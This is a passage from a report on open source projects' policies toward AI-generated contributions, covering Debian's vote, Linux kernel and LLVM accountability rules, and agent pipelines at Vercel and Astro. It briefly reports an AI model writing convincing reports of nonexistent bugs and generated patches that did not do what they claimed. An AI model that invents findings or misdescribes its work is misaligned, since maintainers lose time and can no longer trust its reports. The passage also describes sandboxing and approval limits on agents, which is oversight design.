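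Existing projects can stay on SourceHut if they adopt a compatible policy for future work, and the staff won't punish past use of AI. Enforcement relies on an honour system, with no automated detection. People who lie about using AI risk having their accounts suspended. Those who want to keep using it must move elsewhere, but they have no fixed deadline. The staff also promised to act against anyone who harasses users over past use of AI.

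SourceHut shares Codeberg's complaints about wasted computing time and abusive web crawlers, but its staff write that their reasons are mainly political and ethical. Climate change is their biggest concern. They acknowledge that language models find real bugs and have made open source software more robust, but conclude that the benefits do not justify the harm.

### Whether a host should be neutral

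Armin Ronacher, who created the Python web framework Flask, objected to Codeberg's decision two days after voting closed. In *Codeberg Divides* (Ronacher, 2026), he accepts that the association had every right to make it, but argues that developers need a host to be predictable and reasonably neutral towards the open source software it stores, and that a majority vote doesn't guarantee either.

He also finds the rule too vague to follow, because he could not say what percentage of his recent projects AI had written. He argues that Codeberg should say so if it wants no AI involvement, and should write rules about spam and excessive resource use if it objects to those. He expects people in the middle to leave. He would have liked to see an association compete seriously with GitHub, and he thinks AI can help open source developers take power back from large corporations.

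Codeberg's guidelines partly address the complaint about percentages. Moderators will look at a project's community, history and use of resources, which are easier to see than the share of code that a model wrote. But a busy project with many users, whose maintainers now write almost everything with agents, fits both the group that is unlikely to be affected and the group that may be unwelcome, so its maintainers would have to ask a moderator. Codeberg concedes that it has no easy answer for people who want to know whether their projects are welcome.

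SourceHut's terms, which came a month later, are closer to the clear rule that Ronacher preferred. The staff still decide borderline cases, but a developer who uses AI to write code knows that she should use another host.

Codeberg and SourceHut reject the argument that code hosts should be neutral. Codeberg describes itself as a place for people to improve software together, and sees no reason to spend donations on generated programs that nobody else will look at. SourceHut's staff write that every organisation has politics, and that they have the expertise to take a position on software and open source. They also point out that anyone can run SourceHut's software on their own server. A host's refusal is therefore less serious than exclusion from open source altogether, though moving a project still takes work and the project can lose contributors. Neutrality matters more if a host is hard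 to replace, and Codeberg and SourceHut are much easier to replace than GitHub.

### KDE's unfinished debate

By late September 2026, KDE had not decided whether to ban generated code. Its developers had been discussing a policy since at least November 2025, and a draft in the mailing-list thread *Super Simple AI Policy proposal* made contributors responsible for every change, whether they wrote it, generated it or copied it from the internet. In the same thread, Lahtinen (2026) described putting draft guidelines on KDE's wiki in March and being surprised that they went live immediately.

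A later attempt at stricter guidelines collapsed. In *KDE and AI, and you, and me*, Nate (2026) describes drafting them after developers complained about AI slop. The guidelines would have made clear that maintainers could ignore or close such submissions. The first draft was generally well received. Then people online discovered that KDE's annual conference had accepted a talk calling for an "AI-native KDE", and a public row followed. When he posted a second draft, two strangers argued beneath it about the morality of AI, and one published the other's personal details. Somebody outside the project set up a website campaigning for a complete ban, and Nate recognised only one KDE contributor among its signatories.

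The draft was withdrawn. Nate, who wrote it, says that people who disapproved of AI, mostly from outside KDE, derailed an attempt to restrict it. He is not a neutral source, but he shares many of their concerns about AI and does not use it to automate his own work.

### Debian's vote

Debian's developers reached a decision by voting on eight proposals from 15 to 28 August 2026. They ranked the proposals and "none of the above" in order of preference. Debian compares the options in pairs, and an option that beats every other one wins.

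Geiger's proposal would have added a ban to the Social Contract, Debian's statement of its commitments to users and free software. The ban would have covered packaging, documentation, translations and Debian's own software, but not the outside programs Debian distributes, which it can hardly refuse. Thorsten Glaser had earlier proposed that work made with a model could be no freer than the model. A reply in *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026) pointed out that Glaser's rule would exclude the Linux kernel, the Python interpreter and the compiler project LLVM.

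Gard Spreemann offered a narrower ban, under which contributors could use AI to research, analyse or criticise but could not submit its output. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) gives the results:

| Proposal | Votes for and against, compared with "none of the above" | Votes for and against, compared with the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Ban AI contributions through the Social Contract | 144–257 | 115–287 |
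| Reject AI as far as practical | 176–230 | 127–272 |
| Ban generated output ("Debian is created by humans") | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| Avoid AI because of the climate | 225–176 | 154–244 |
| Accept AI for Debian-specific work | 259–146 | 115–232 |
| Take a cautious approach | 276–133 | 130–210 |
| Allow AI with conditions | 267–139 | 148–203 |
| **Responsible use of generative AI (winner)** | 281–126 | – |

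Geiger's ban needed a three-to-one majority because it would have changed the Social Contract, but it fell well short of even a simple majority. Still, a narrow majority preferred Spreemann's ban on generated output to adopting none of the proposals, and a larger majority preferred Levsen's climate statement. Both lost heavily to the winning text.

That text, by Marc Haber, neither endorses nor prohibits generative AI. Contributors must understand, review and test what they submit, and are responsible for its quality and legal status, as with any other work. Anyone planning automated changes across many packages should seek agreement first, and a person should oversee the process and remain accountable for it. Debian encourages contributors to disclose AI use but does not require it. As Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out, reviewers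 still have only the change itself to judge by.

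## Projects that accept AI help if a named person answers for it

Debian's winning text is a version of the most common position on AI contributions, which allows any tool as long as a person understands the change, can explain it to reviewers and stays responsible for it. Under such a policy, the user who fixed the photo-sorting program could let an agent write the whole patch if she checked it and could explain it as well as if she had written it.

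### The Linux kernel's sign-off rule

Corbet (2025), writing at LWN, a news site that covers Linux development, traces the kernel's debate to a June 2025 talk by Sasha Levin, a kernel developer who had used a language model to generate a patch. That December, senior kernel developers discussed AI tools in Tokyo at the Maintainers Summit, a small annual meeting. Levin began with the points on which he saw agreement, according to LWN's report of the session, *Leading items* (2025). A person must be accountable for every patch, and patches produced with no human involvement were unwelcome. Maintainers could accept or reject generated work as they saw fit, and contributors should disclose their tools in some way.

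Steve Rostedt raised the legal risk of generated code. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable kernel releases, answered that the existing sign-off process should cover it. Rostedt agreed that the submitter would be responsible, but said the kernel would still need a large clean-up if a court ruled years later that a model violated copyright. Ted Ts'o replied that developers can already submit code without their employer's permission, and that this has almost never caused trouble. Jiri Kosina thought the problem could grow as code became easier to produce.

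Levin then wrote a document that shipped with Linux 7.0, as It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reported. Under the Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI agent must not add a sign-off, because only humans can legally certify the DCO. The person who submits the patch has four duties:

- review all the generated code;
- make sure it complies with the kernel's licensing requirements;
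- add their own sign-off;
- take full responsibility for the contribution.

The document does not define full responsibility or specify how long it lasts. The Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* give a more practical standard, which is that contributors must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. The guidelines apply whenever a tool created a meaningful part of the contribution, such as a sorting function from a chatbot or a file that an assistant generated and a person then cleaned up by hand. They don't cover spelling corrections or mechanical renaming. Maintainers may treat a generated patch like any other, ask for extra testing, review it later than human work or reject it outright.

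The current version of the Linux kernel document also includes instructions for AI assistants that look for bugs. An assistant must try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write a fix, check that the fix works and state what it could not test. It then leaves the result for a person to review and "must never send anything itself". According to the instructions, these rules exist because maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports and untested fixes.

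In October 2026 the kernel's maintainers agreed to drop a separate rule that contributors should label AI-assisted patches. The sign-off rule remains in place, and contributors still take full responsibility for what they submit, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel project, argued that developers should understand what they are doing, whatever tools they use.

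### LLVM's "human in the loop" and its neighbours

LLVM managed without a formal policy against nuisance contributions until language models produced more of them in 2025, according to *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*, the description of the change that introduced LLVM's new rules in January 2026. Reid Kleckner, who proposed the policy, started from a draft based on one by Fedora, a Linux distribution. It's FOSS reported that he replaced vague phrases such as "owning the contribution" with explicit duties to review one's work and answer questions about it. The shift may have been smaller than that suggests, since an October 2025 draft in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* already told contributors to "review, test, and understand everything you submit".

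Under the final policy, LLVM contributors may use whatever tools they like, but must read and review all generated code or text before asking anyone else to look at it. This also applies to design proposals, bug reports and review comments. The contributor is always the author. LLVM strongly recommends that contributors write pull request descriptions themselves, using a tool for translation or copy-editing if they need one.

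LLVM goes further than the kernel in three ways. It bans agents that act in its online spaces without human approval, whereas the kernel's sign-off rule stops such an agent only because nobody has signed. LLVM also forbids using AI to fix issues labelled "good first issue", even if the contributor understands the fix. These issues are rarely urgent, and they exist so that newcomers can learn the code. Finally, contributors have to consider whether a change is worth the effort of reviewing it. LLVM calls a contribution "extractive" if it isn't, so maintainers can turn down a correct patch that its author understands.

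The policy has one exception, for a bot that uses a language model to help maintain some of LLVM's build files. The project council approved it after a public proposal and will consider any other exceptions individually.

Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, requires contributors to disclose AI help, according to an LWN report quoted in the kernel mailing-list thread *coding-assistants*. Godot's 2026 rules are stricter but don't ban AI completely. Most commenters in the forum thread *Changes to Godot Contribution Policies* welcomed the rules. One said that some people wanted Godot to refuse all AI work, but argued that nobody could enforce such a ban because AI detectors are so inaccurate.

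### How a reviewer tests understanding

A maintainer can't see whether a contributor understands a patch, so she has to ask. For the photo-sorting program, she might ask why the patch converts the file name when the program displays it instead of when it first reads it. Someone who had traced the crash could explain what happens at each point and why converting the name on reading would be worse. Linux kernel maintainers may ask for this sort of explanation to make sure that the submitter fully understands the code.

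A contributor's answer to a maintainer's question can reveal a mistake in the patch. It also gives the maintainer some idea of whether the contributor could repair the code later and is learning from the review. If the contributor pastes her question into a model and returns the output, the answer may be correct, but she learns nothing about the contributor. The maintainers of typescript-eslint, a tool that checks TypeScript code, have complained about "babysitting someone's Claude instance". A maintainer would do better to run the model herself, since she would get the same answers sooner.

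Written questions work well for exposing people who relay nonsense, like those Cro described at Zig. They work less well as models improve, because a capable model can convincingly explain code it has just written, which makes a good answer weak evidence that the contributor understands the change. A video call would be harder to fake, but it would take more of the maintainer's time, as the Google Summer of Code mentors found when they began relying more on meeting applicants.

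### Why a person has to answer

Suppose that six months after the merge, the accent fix turns out to damage file names on another operating system. The maintainers want to know what the author tested and why she chose that approach. She may remember, and she can help with the repair and avoid the same mistake in her next patch. If she ignores the problem, the maintainers can examine her next patch more sceptically or refuse it.

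An agent's operator could start a new session to investigate, but that session would have to infer the reasons for the change from the code and any surviving records, much as the maintainer would. Punishing the model also makes little sense, because careful contributors use the same one and an operator can open another account in minutes. The strongest reason to require a name is that only a person or an organisation has a reputation that can suffer for a bad contribution.

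Maintainers can correct AI tools too, which weakens the argument that a person can learn from review. In Tokyo, Levin observed that AI tools "listen", and that models will comply with rules that maintainers add to the documentation. A correction in an instruction file can reach every agent that reads it, while explaining the same thing to a newcomer teaches only one person. The kernel's bug-hunting steps rely on this. But somebody still has to decide what belongs in the file, and projects find those people among contributors who learned the code well enough to become maintainers.

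Requiring a responsible person also lets projects benefit from experienced developers' use of AI. Kroah-Hartman has used AI-assisted fuzzing, which feeds a program unusual input to provoke failures, on the kernel's file-sharing code. He submitted fixes for the problems he found and told reviewers to verify everything independently, according to It's FOSS. A ban on generated code might have excluded those fixes, depending on how he wrote them. Under the kernel's rule, reviewers knew whom to ask about them.

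### People who sign without reading

A contributor can add a sign-off without opening the file. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) describes a January 2026 exchange in which Lorenzo Stoakes pressed for kernel documentation aimed at AI slop. Torvalds replied that documentation would never fix the problem, because people who send slop don't label it. His point also applies to a rule that contributors read their own patches. The kernel has asked for sign-offs since 2004, yet one reviewer gave up memory-management duties over the time lost to slop, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*.

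One reply is that a sign-off can be useful without detecting dishonesty, because it makes a particular person responsible for a false statement. In the mailing-list thread *Documentation*, Kroah-Hartman took a similar view of labels for AI-assisted patches. He wrote that he could ask contributors whether they had used a model, and if they lied, "that's on them". That responsibility deters people who have something to lose, such as an employer's good name or the chance to contribute again, but it does little to deter a stranger who wants one merged patch for a CV. A reviewer has also already spent time on the patch by the time anyone catches the lie.

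Permission to stop reviewing early is probably the more useful protection. Kernel maintainers may reject a patch without detailed review if its author can't defend it. At LLVM, a maintainer who suspects a violation can paste in a standard reply asking the contributor to justify the review, which leaves the next piece of work to the contributor. The maintainer can also label the pull request "extractive" to warn other reviewers, and moderators can lock the conversation if the contributor doesn't improve it. Someone still has to notice the problem, though, and a clumsy but honest newcomer may get the same reply as a careless one.

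Even people who read a patch carefully miss mistakes. At the Tokyo summit, Jens Axboe described giving a five-line patch with a known bug to three human reviewers, none of whom found it. An automated tool found the bug, a reversed condition. This is only one anecdote, but it is a reason to ask the signer for tests as well as a promise that she has read the code.

### Changes too large to understand

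When Christian Brauner asked the developers in Tokyo who used language models for coding, about four raised their hands. At the next summit, in October 2026, the graphics maintainer Dave Airlie guessed that roughly 90% of kernel contributors now used them, according to Linux Stans. A show of hands among maintainers and a guess about all contributors can't measure the increase, but the atmosphere had plainly changed. Torvalds has since credited AI fixes with most of the progress in a kernel release, Tom's Hardware reported in *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. If agents also write much larger changes, reading every line could take so long that the agent saves its user little time, and many people would start to skim.

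Torvalds sarcastically suggested that developers who wanted to restrict AI should give up compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions, and write in assembly language. Programmers do trust compilers without reading their output, but a compiler follows the defined rules of a programming language, and the project keeps the source code that a person wrote. When an agent writes a patch, the project keeps the agent's output, which maintainers have to read and change for years. Kernel contributors who generate most of a patch from a few prompts should include those prompts, and a maintainer may suggest a better prompt instead of correcting the code. This helps during review, but maintainers still have to maintain the code itself.

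If contributors can't understand a change, LLVM's answer is to make it smaller or simpler. Human reviewers usually can't understand a patch that its own author can't, so requiring the author to understand it adds little to the limit that review already imposes. This argument is convincing as long as people do the reviewing. Torvalds predicted in Tokyo that once language models began submitting kernel code, the project would need automated systems to review it. Alexei Starovoitov said that automated reviews at Meta were already good about 60% of the time and made some good points in another 20%. If machines do most of the writing and reviewing, the signer's own reading could become the slowest step, and pressure to relax the rule would grow.

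Contributors can also supply evidence that is easier to check than the code. LLVM's policy gives the example of a pull request with a proof from Alive2, a tool that checks whether a compiler optimisation preserves what a program does. The policy describes the proof as a strong signal of value and correctness. The contributor could answer for such a change by explaining what the proof covers and what it leaves out. For a kernel bug, a small program that triggers the fault before the fix and not after it is also evidence that the fix works, though less complete than a proof. Neither kind of evidence shows whether the change is sensibly designed or will be easy to extend.

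The Linux kernel and LLVM currently require contributors to review all the code an AI generates for them. People can be accountable for work without knowing it in that much detail, as the head of an engineering team often is. If the projects wanted to relax the requirement and keep contributors accountable, they would have to decide which parts of a change the person who signs off on it must still be able to explain, and what evidence to accept for the rest.

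## Projects that judge only the result, and projects that run their own agents

The Linux kernel and LLVM accept generated code on special terms. Maintainers of other projects see nothing special about machine-written code, so some hold a generated patch to the same standard as any other. Others reason that if an agent can write the patch, they may as well run the agent themselves, so an outsider helps more by describing a problem clearly than by sending code.

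### The same standard whatever the tool

The curl maintainers apply the same rules to contributors who write their own patches and those who have an agent write them. Contributors must follow the project's style, document the change, add tests, answer reviewers' questions and make sure they are allowed to submit the code. If a contributor stops replying, the maintainers assume she has lost interest and tend to drop the change. Their rule of thumb for AI is that if someone can tell it helped, the contributor has more work to do.

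Outsiders sometimes mistake curl for a project that bans AI. *Building a software factory for AI SDK* (Grammel and Dodds, 2026) counts curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, among maintainers who block AI-generated submissions, but curl's rules explicitly allow code written with AI's help. The confusion may come from curl's much stricter rules for security reports. Anyone who used AI to look for a vulnerability must disclose it, check that the problem exists and explain it in their own words. The maintainers immediately ban people who send made-up reports. Yang and colleagues record that the maintainers also blamed the incentives of their bug bounty for these reports. The maintainers prioritize investigating every security report, so a made-up one interrupts other work, while a weak pull request can wait.

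Stenberg explains in *A human in control* (2026) that people and AI both make mistakes, and that developers invented tests and code review to catch them. A person decides every merge at curl. Stenberg finds human reviewers much better than review bots, but the bots often point out a problem or two worth fixing in a complicated change after people can find nothing more.

The maintainers of Oh My Zsh began discussing AI use after first-time contributors started sending larger pull requests, some with changes unrelated to their stated purpose. Robby Russell, the project's creator, explains in *Humans in the Loop* (2026) why the team didn't write a separate AI policy. He doubts that anyone can say where AI use begins, because editors complete lines of code and other tools rewrite descriptions. He once asked a Copilot agent to update a few links. A human reviewer noticed a problem, and the team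 corrected the change and merged it. Some people said they would stop using Oh My Zsh, partly because of that change.

Russell's team added a section on AI to its general contribution guide and a place in the pull request template where contributors can mention AI use if it is relevant. He writes that the team is interested in accountability and "not interested in policing tooling."

That accountability goes beyond the result. Contributors to Oh My Zsh must understand every line, explain what changed and be able to debug it "without regenerating your way out of the problem". In practice this is close to LLVM's rule, although LLVM's maintainers wrote theirs specifically for generated work. curl comes closer to judging the code alone, but it still requires an author who answers questions. A project that judged only the result would have to accept a good patch from an unsupervised agent.

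Under a common standard, maintainers don't have to guess which tool produced a patch, and contributors gain nothing by lying about it. Maintainers can also use AI themselves without applying a different rule to outside contributors, and they don't have to rewrite the standard whenever the tools change.

### Projects that welcome agent work

The 20 projects whose policies encourage generated code generally ask for something in return. OpenClaw, an AI assistant that a non-profit foundation develops, welcomes what its maintainers call "vibe-coded" pull requests, meaning changes that people produce mainly by prompting a model. In a copy of OpenClaw's contribution guide from March 2026, contributors must:

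- mark the pull request as AI-assisted;
- state how thoroughly they tested it;
- confirm that they understand what the code does;
- include their prompts or session logs if possible.

Contributors with access to OpenAI's Codex should also use it to review their change, and address its findings before asking for human review. If a review bot comments on the pull request, the contributor must resolve or reply to the comments. This moves part of the first review, and its cost, from the maintainers to the contributor. Although OpenClaw welcomes AI contributions, it refuses changes that only reorganise existing code unless a maintainer has asked for them.

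The policy of Plate, a toolkit for building text editors, shares some of OpenClaw's wording, including its description of AI pull requests as "first-class citizens". PicoClaw, another AI assistant, was largely the work of AI. Its maintainers ask contributors to label their code "fully AI-generated", "mostly AI-generated" or "mostly human-written", as Hora and colleagues describe. Contributors must have reviewed and validated even the fully AI-generated code. The maintainers of gemini-voyager are more relaxed, and tell contributors that they needn't fully understand every line an agent generates.

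OpenClaw's maintainers also use agents to handle incoming issues and pull requests. In a post quoted by Reece (2026), OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, describes running about 100 Codex agents that review every issue and pull request. If somebody fixes a bug, an agent will eventually find and close the report of it, even if the report is six months old. The bot that does this, ClawSweeper, can also propose closing a pull request with more than 50,000 changed lines before any model reads it, unless a maintainer has made an exception. The reviewing agent has no permission to change anything on GitHub. It only proposes an action, which separate software carries out after checking that the issue or pull request is still in the same state.

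### The cost of judging the result

Russell acknowledges that a common standard doesn't reduce the work of applying it. The maintainers of Metasploit, a security-testing tool, received AI-assisted changes that looked neat, but Yang and colleagues quote a remark that the code "did nothing it said it did".

In *Stay away from my trash!*, Ruiz (2026) describes the same problem at tldraw, a drawing tool for web applications. Generated pull requests looked good and passed the tests, and his team had started merging some before he noticed a pattern. The contributors nearly always ignored the project's template, and some abandoned large changes because they had never signed the contributor agreement. When he looked them up, he found they had sent dozens of pull requests to dozens of projects. A reviewer following a standard concerned only with code would ignore this behaviour.

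Supporters of the common standard can ask for better evidence, such as test logs or a way to reproduce the bug, but so far they do this less often than projects with AI-specific rules. Yang and colleagues found such requirements in 31% of their quality-first projects (four of 13) and 50% of their accountability projects. Because the first group is so small, the difference is only suggestive.

### Why maintainers might run the agent themselves

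In December 2025 the Open Transit Software Foundation told contributors that if it wanted AI-generated pull requests, it would generate them itself. For that reason, Brethorst (2025) asked in *Our Policy on AI-Generated Contributions* for thoughtful work from developers who understand their code. A month later, Ruiz started from much the same idea and concluded that tldraw should stop accepting outside code.

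He uses AI to write code and expects his team to do the same. But he thinks that someone who knows the codebase can now get good code from an agent so easily that there is little reason to want it from anyone else. When he contributed arrowheads to Excalidraw, another drawing tool, the hard part was designing how users would choose them, which took several rounds of discussion with the maintainers. He writes that with today's tools, the discussion would still have been necessary, but the final code would have been "almost ceremonial".

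An outsider's agent may start work on an issue without anyone checking that the issue makes sense, as happened by accident at tldraw. Ruiz had written a command that used Claude to turn his hurried notes about bugs into full issues. If a note was too vague, Claude sometimes wrote a convincing report of a bug that didn't exist. Outsiders then gave those issues to their own agents and sent in fixes for the imaginary bugs. Ruiz would have checked the issues before starting work on them. He could have reduced this problem by marking unchecked issues as drafts. A stranger's patch for a draft would still only take up his time, though the draft itself is useful to him as a reminder.

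He concludes that reviewing bad generated code wastes time, and that he could have produced good generated code himself. Since reviewers can no longer easily tell good code from bad, he puts the value of an outside contribution at "probably less than zero". His judgement is about ordinary changes to a codebase his team knows well. It applies less easily to a contributor who owns unusual hardware or understands part of the program better than the maintainers do.

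### Vercel's agents for the AI SDK

Vercel, a cloud hosting company, has described in more detail how maintainers can run their own agents. Its AI SDK is a library for building AI features into applications. By late June 2026 the project had more than 1,000 open issues and almost 800 open pull requests, and it was receiving over 100 new issues a month. Grammel and Dodds explain that giving maintainers more coding agents wouldn't have solved this, because each change would still have needed one person's full attention. They wanted to speed up reviews without letting agents merge anything.

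Vercel built a system it calls a software factory, with a separate agent for each kind of task, including classifying reports, reproducing and fixing bugs, analysing and implementing features, reviewing pull requests and updating documentation. The team considered using one agent for everything but expected it to be harder to test and repair. Because a stranger's bug report could contain an attack, each agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment with only the passwords and keys it needs for its task.

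On 24 July a user asked for a way to exclude certain websites when the AI SDK ran an OpenAI web search. The request went through these steps:

1. A classification agent labelled the issue as a feature request.
2. An analysis agent wrote a small program that tried to use the feature. The program failed, confirming that the feature didn't exist. The agent then wrote a specification and checked that the change would fit the library's design without breaking existing applications.
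3. An implementation agent wrote the code, ran a real search with Wikipedia blocked and opened a pull request with the result as evidence.
4. A review agent rated the risks as low or absent and approved the change.
5. Lars Grammel, a Vercel engineer, read the evidence, reviewed the code and merged it.
6. An agent prepared versions of the change for two older releases. One of these conflicted with existing code, and the agent pushed a fix 17 minutes later. Grammel reviewed and merged both.

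The outsider supplied only the request. In this account, no maintainer acted until the fifth step, when the code already existed, so Grammel had to decide whether Vercel wanted the feature as well as whether the code was correct. Had he rejected it, the work would have used computing time but little of his own. Vercel expects reviewers to glance at a documentation fix and thoroughly review a new public interface. This saves time only if the agents judge the risk correctly. The reviewer also relies on evidence that the same system produced, so agents could share a mistaken assumption from the specification through to the tests.

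Grammel prefers his own agents mainly because he knows their record. In a video that Latent Space quotes, he said the team can come to trust an agent with a particular set of instructions if it has repeatedly fixed one kind of bug well. A maintainer usually has no such record for a stranger's agent, even if it runs on the same model. When one of Vercel's agents makes a mistake, the team can improve its instructions or add a test case, and later runs benefit.

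### Letting the reporter test the fix

The maintainers of Astro, a framework for building websites, involve the person who reported a bug again before a pull request exists. Phillips describes four stages in *How we built a software factory to drive Astro's GitHub issue count*. One agent reproduces the bug, another finds its cause, a third checks whether the behaviour is a mistake, and a fourth writes a fix and tests. The agents work separately because a model working on a fix tends to produce one even when nothing is wrong. Each passes its findings to the next in a written report.

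The system then publishes a preview version of Astro and asks the reporter to try it. It opens a pull request only if the reporter confirms that the fix works. In the photo-sorting example, the user would install a preview of the program and check that it could open her files with accented names. She would be testing the fix under the exact conditions that caused the crash, which the maintainers may not have. InfoQ (2026) describes an actual case from July, in which a reporter confirmed the bot's fix for Astro's Container API.

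Someone who reports a bug can confirm only that the fix works for them. While fixing a series of related bugs, Astro's agent kept changing the same condition. Each change fixed the reported bug but broke something else, which the tests didn't catch. The agent stopped changing the condition after a maintainer added a comment explaining what it was for. Phillips treats such failures as signs that the code is unclear or needs more tests, and he argues that fixing these problems helps human developers too.

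Metabase, which makes data-analysis software, has automated less of this work. Its agent focuses on reproducing reported bugs, according to *Meet Repro-Bot, our GitHub issue triage agent* (Voxland, 2026).

### What the projects measured

Vercel has also used agents to research old reports about Next.js, its web framework. In Hernanz (2026), in *How we closed 1,500 GitHub issues in one month*, and in the posts about the AI SDK and Astro, the clearest measure of success is the number of open issues:

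| Project | Before | After | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI SDK | 1,022 | 844 | Late June to early August |
| Astro | Over 200 | About 30 | Several months, up to August |
| Next.js | 2,244 | 995 | 10 August to 4 September |

Four weeks after Vercel put the AI SDK system into production, its agents were writing 25% to 35% of the pull requests that the team merged into the main version each week. They wrote more than half of those merged into one older version, which had missed many fixes because adapting them took too much effort. The agents also closed more than three quarters of the issues that the project closed in July.

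A shorter list of issues doesn't mean that agents fixed that many bugs. Of the 1,462 issues that Next.js closed, 37% described bugs that somebody had already fixed, 19% were duplicates and 16% concerned behaviour the developers had intended. Closing such issues is still useful because they make current problems harder to find. By 4 September, people had asked to reopen only three, which Hernanz takes as a sign that most decisions were right. This is weak evidence, because many reports were old and the people who filed them may not have been watching, and the two weeks allowed for objections had not yet passed for the latest closures.

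None of the three posts measures how much time maintainers spent on review before and after adopting agents, although saving that time was the main purpose at the AI SDK. Grammel and Dodds give no later figure for the 800 pull requests. Vercel and Cloudflare, which published the Astro post, also sell services on which these systems run. Their figures show that agents can clear a backlog at a well-funded project, but only an independent comparison would show how much maintainers' work fell.

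### Closing the door to outside code

A project can run its own agents and still take outside pull requests. The AI SDK's agents process outside pull requests as well as issues, and Astro's maintainers still work with contributors. tldraw and Flue restrict outside contributions more.

In January 2026 Ruiz announced that tldraw would automatically close outside pull requests. Yang and colleagues recorded the rule as a temporary measure until GitHub provided better controls. Five months after the announcement, Ruiz reaffirmed the policy, citing his team's greater use of agents, contributors' changing habits and security concerns. GitHub now offers pull request limits. tldraw's contribution guide invites people to open an issue and, if code would help the discussion, to link to a branch in their own copy of the repository. tldraw's source code is public, but the project describes itself as "source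 available" rather than open source.

Flue is a framework for building agents that Fred Schott, Astro's creator, developed from Astro's issue system. Its maintainers have pull requests automatically closed and turned into issues for bugs or discussions for new features. The team decides what to work on before sending agents to research, design and implement it, whereas in the AI SDK's example the human decision came after the code. A contributor's patch can still be useful as an illustration, but nobody has to review it line by line.

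The developer of FrankenTUI, a toolkit for text-based interfaces, merges no outside changes, not even typo fixes. According to FrankenTUI's *Project Philosophy*, Claude or Codex reviews submissions for him, and he then decides whether to write his own version of an idea. He says he can't review outside work as fast as he develops software, and that he would be responsible for any bug he merged. He also wants to change the design without worrying about contributors who depend on it. Someone who proposes a fix is still named on the issue, but the developer is listed as the author of the code.

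Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, expects large open source projects to close contributions completely, according to Latent Space. So far, Hora and colleagues have found only three projects that stopped accepting pull requests in response to AI slop. One of them, PocketBase, described its restriction as temporary and still let existing collaborators contribute.

Closing pull requests may also shift maintainers' work to issues. Hernanz reports that coding agents have made it easier to file detailed reports about Next.js, which leaves maintainers with more to investigate. An outsider's agent can invent a bug as easily as Ruiz's agent did. Projects that accept reports but not code still need a way to check those reports, and many will use more agents to do it.

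### Who becomes a maintainer, and who pays

Projects have traditionally found maintainers among people whose patches they reviewed. curl requires several high-quality patches before it gives someone permission to change the code directly. Even OpenClaw, which is enthusiastic about agents, asks prospective maintainers for links to their pull requests and tells anyone who has none to start by submitting some. It also wants the maintainer application to be written entirely by a human. A project that stops accepting outside code loses this evidence about who might maintain it in the future.

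Agents have already made that evidence less useful, as the Google Summer of Code mentors found. Ruiz and Schott would rather get to know people through reports and discussions. These can show whether someone understands users' problems and has good judgement about design, but they reveal less about whether that person can repair the code when the agents fail. Schott admits that having fewer people write the code creates a problem, and asks what happens when its few maintainers go on holiday.

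This is more serious for a volunteer project that can't pay developers, because the only person likely to take over may be a contributor who learned the code through patches. A company can hire developers to maintain its software, and FrankenTUI's author never set out to build a team.

Volunteer projects are also less able to pay for agents. When an outsider submits generated code, that person or their employer has paid for the model that wrote it. A project that closes pull requests and runs its own agents must pay for them itself. Most volunteers have to consider the cost of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Steinberger, by contrast, presents OpenClaw as an attempt to find out how people would build software "if tokens don't matter". The Next.js team ran up to 200 investigations at once, at an average of 30 minutes each. For the whole backlog of 2,244 issues, that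 comes to more than 1,100 hours of agent time, not including the time needed to fix any bugs.

The three posts don't give the costs of these systems, so it isn't clear whether a small project could afford one. Astro's developers have published their software for others to adapt, and their example setup uses Kimi models, which other companies can host because the weights are public. A small project could also automate only bug reproduction, as Metabase did. It would still need someone to set up the agents and correct their instructions, and that person would probably be a maintainer who is already short of time.

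## Does agent work cost maintainers more than it gives?

Projects that refuse outside code often do so because they think it takes more time than it saves. Agents made changes easier to write but not to review, so submissions grow faster than the number of people who can review them, and every weak submission takes reviewers' time away from good ones. This is a strong argument that reviewers will be busier, but whether they end up worse off depends on how many submissions are good, how long the bad ones take to reject and how much work the good ones save.

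### When a queue costs more than it saves

Suppose the photo-sorting program receives 40 pull requests in a month. Its maintainer spends half an hour on each one she rejects and an hour and a half on each one she merges, because merged changes go through several rounds of review. Assume also that she would have needed three hours to write each merged change herself. Under these assumptions, she gains an hour and a half from every merge and loses half an hour on every rejection.

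| Pull requests merged | Hours gained on merges | Hours lost on rejections | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 40 (10%) | 6 | 18 | −12 |
| 10 of 40 (25%) | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| 20 of 40 (50%) | 30 | 10 | +20 |

If rejecting a change takes maintainers *r* hours, merging one takes *m* hours and each merged change saves them *s* hours, they break even on time at an acceptance rate of *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* − *m*). Here *r* is 0.5, *m* is 1.5 and *s* is 3, so the break-even rate is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 3 − 1.5), or 25%.

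Agents can turn a gain into a loss by adding bad submissions, even if the number of good ones doesn't fall. A maintainer who gets ten good patches in a queue of 20 comes out ten hours ahead, but if the queue grows to 60 and still has only ten good patches, she ends up ten hours behind. Agents also make good patches less valuable to her, because she can use an agent herself. If she could now write each change in two hours, the break-even acceptance rate would rise to 50%. If she needed only an hour and a half, no acceptance rate would put her ahead. Ruiz thinks tldraw has reached that point, and Cro says Zig's maintainers were often in that position before agents existed.

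Counting hours leaves out the years of upkeep, the chance that a contributor stays, and the benefit to users of a fix that no maintainer would have found time to write.

### What changed in 294 projects

Afroz and colleagues tested whether the load on projects had grown. They chose 294 active GitHub repositories with at least 5,000 stars from a directory of projects that offer tasks for newcomers. Removing accounts marked as bots left about 1.2 million pull requests and 820,000 issues from January 2023 to December 2025.

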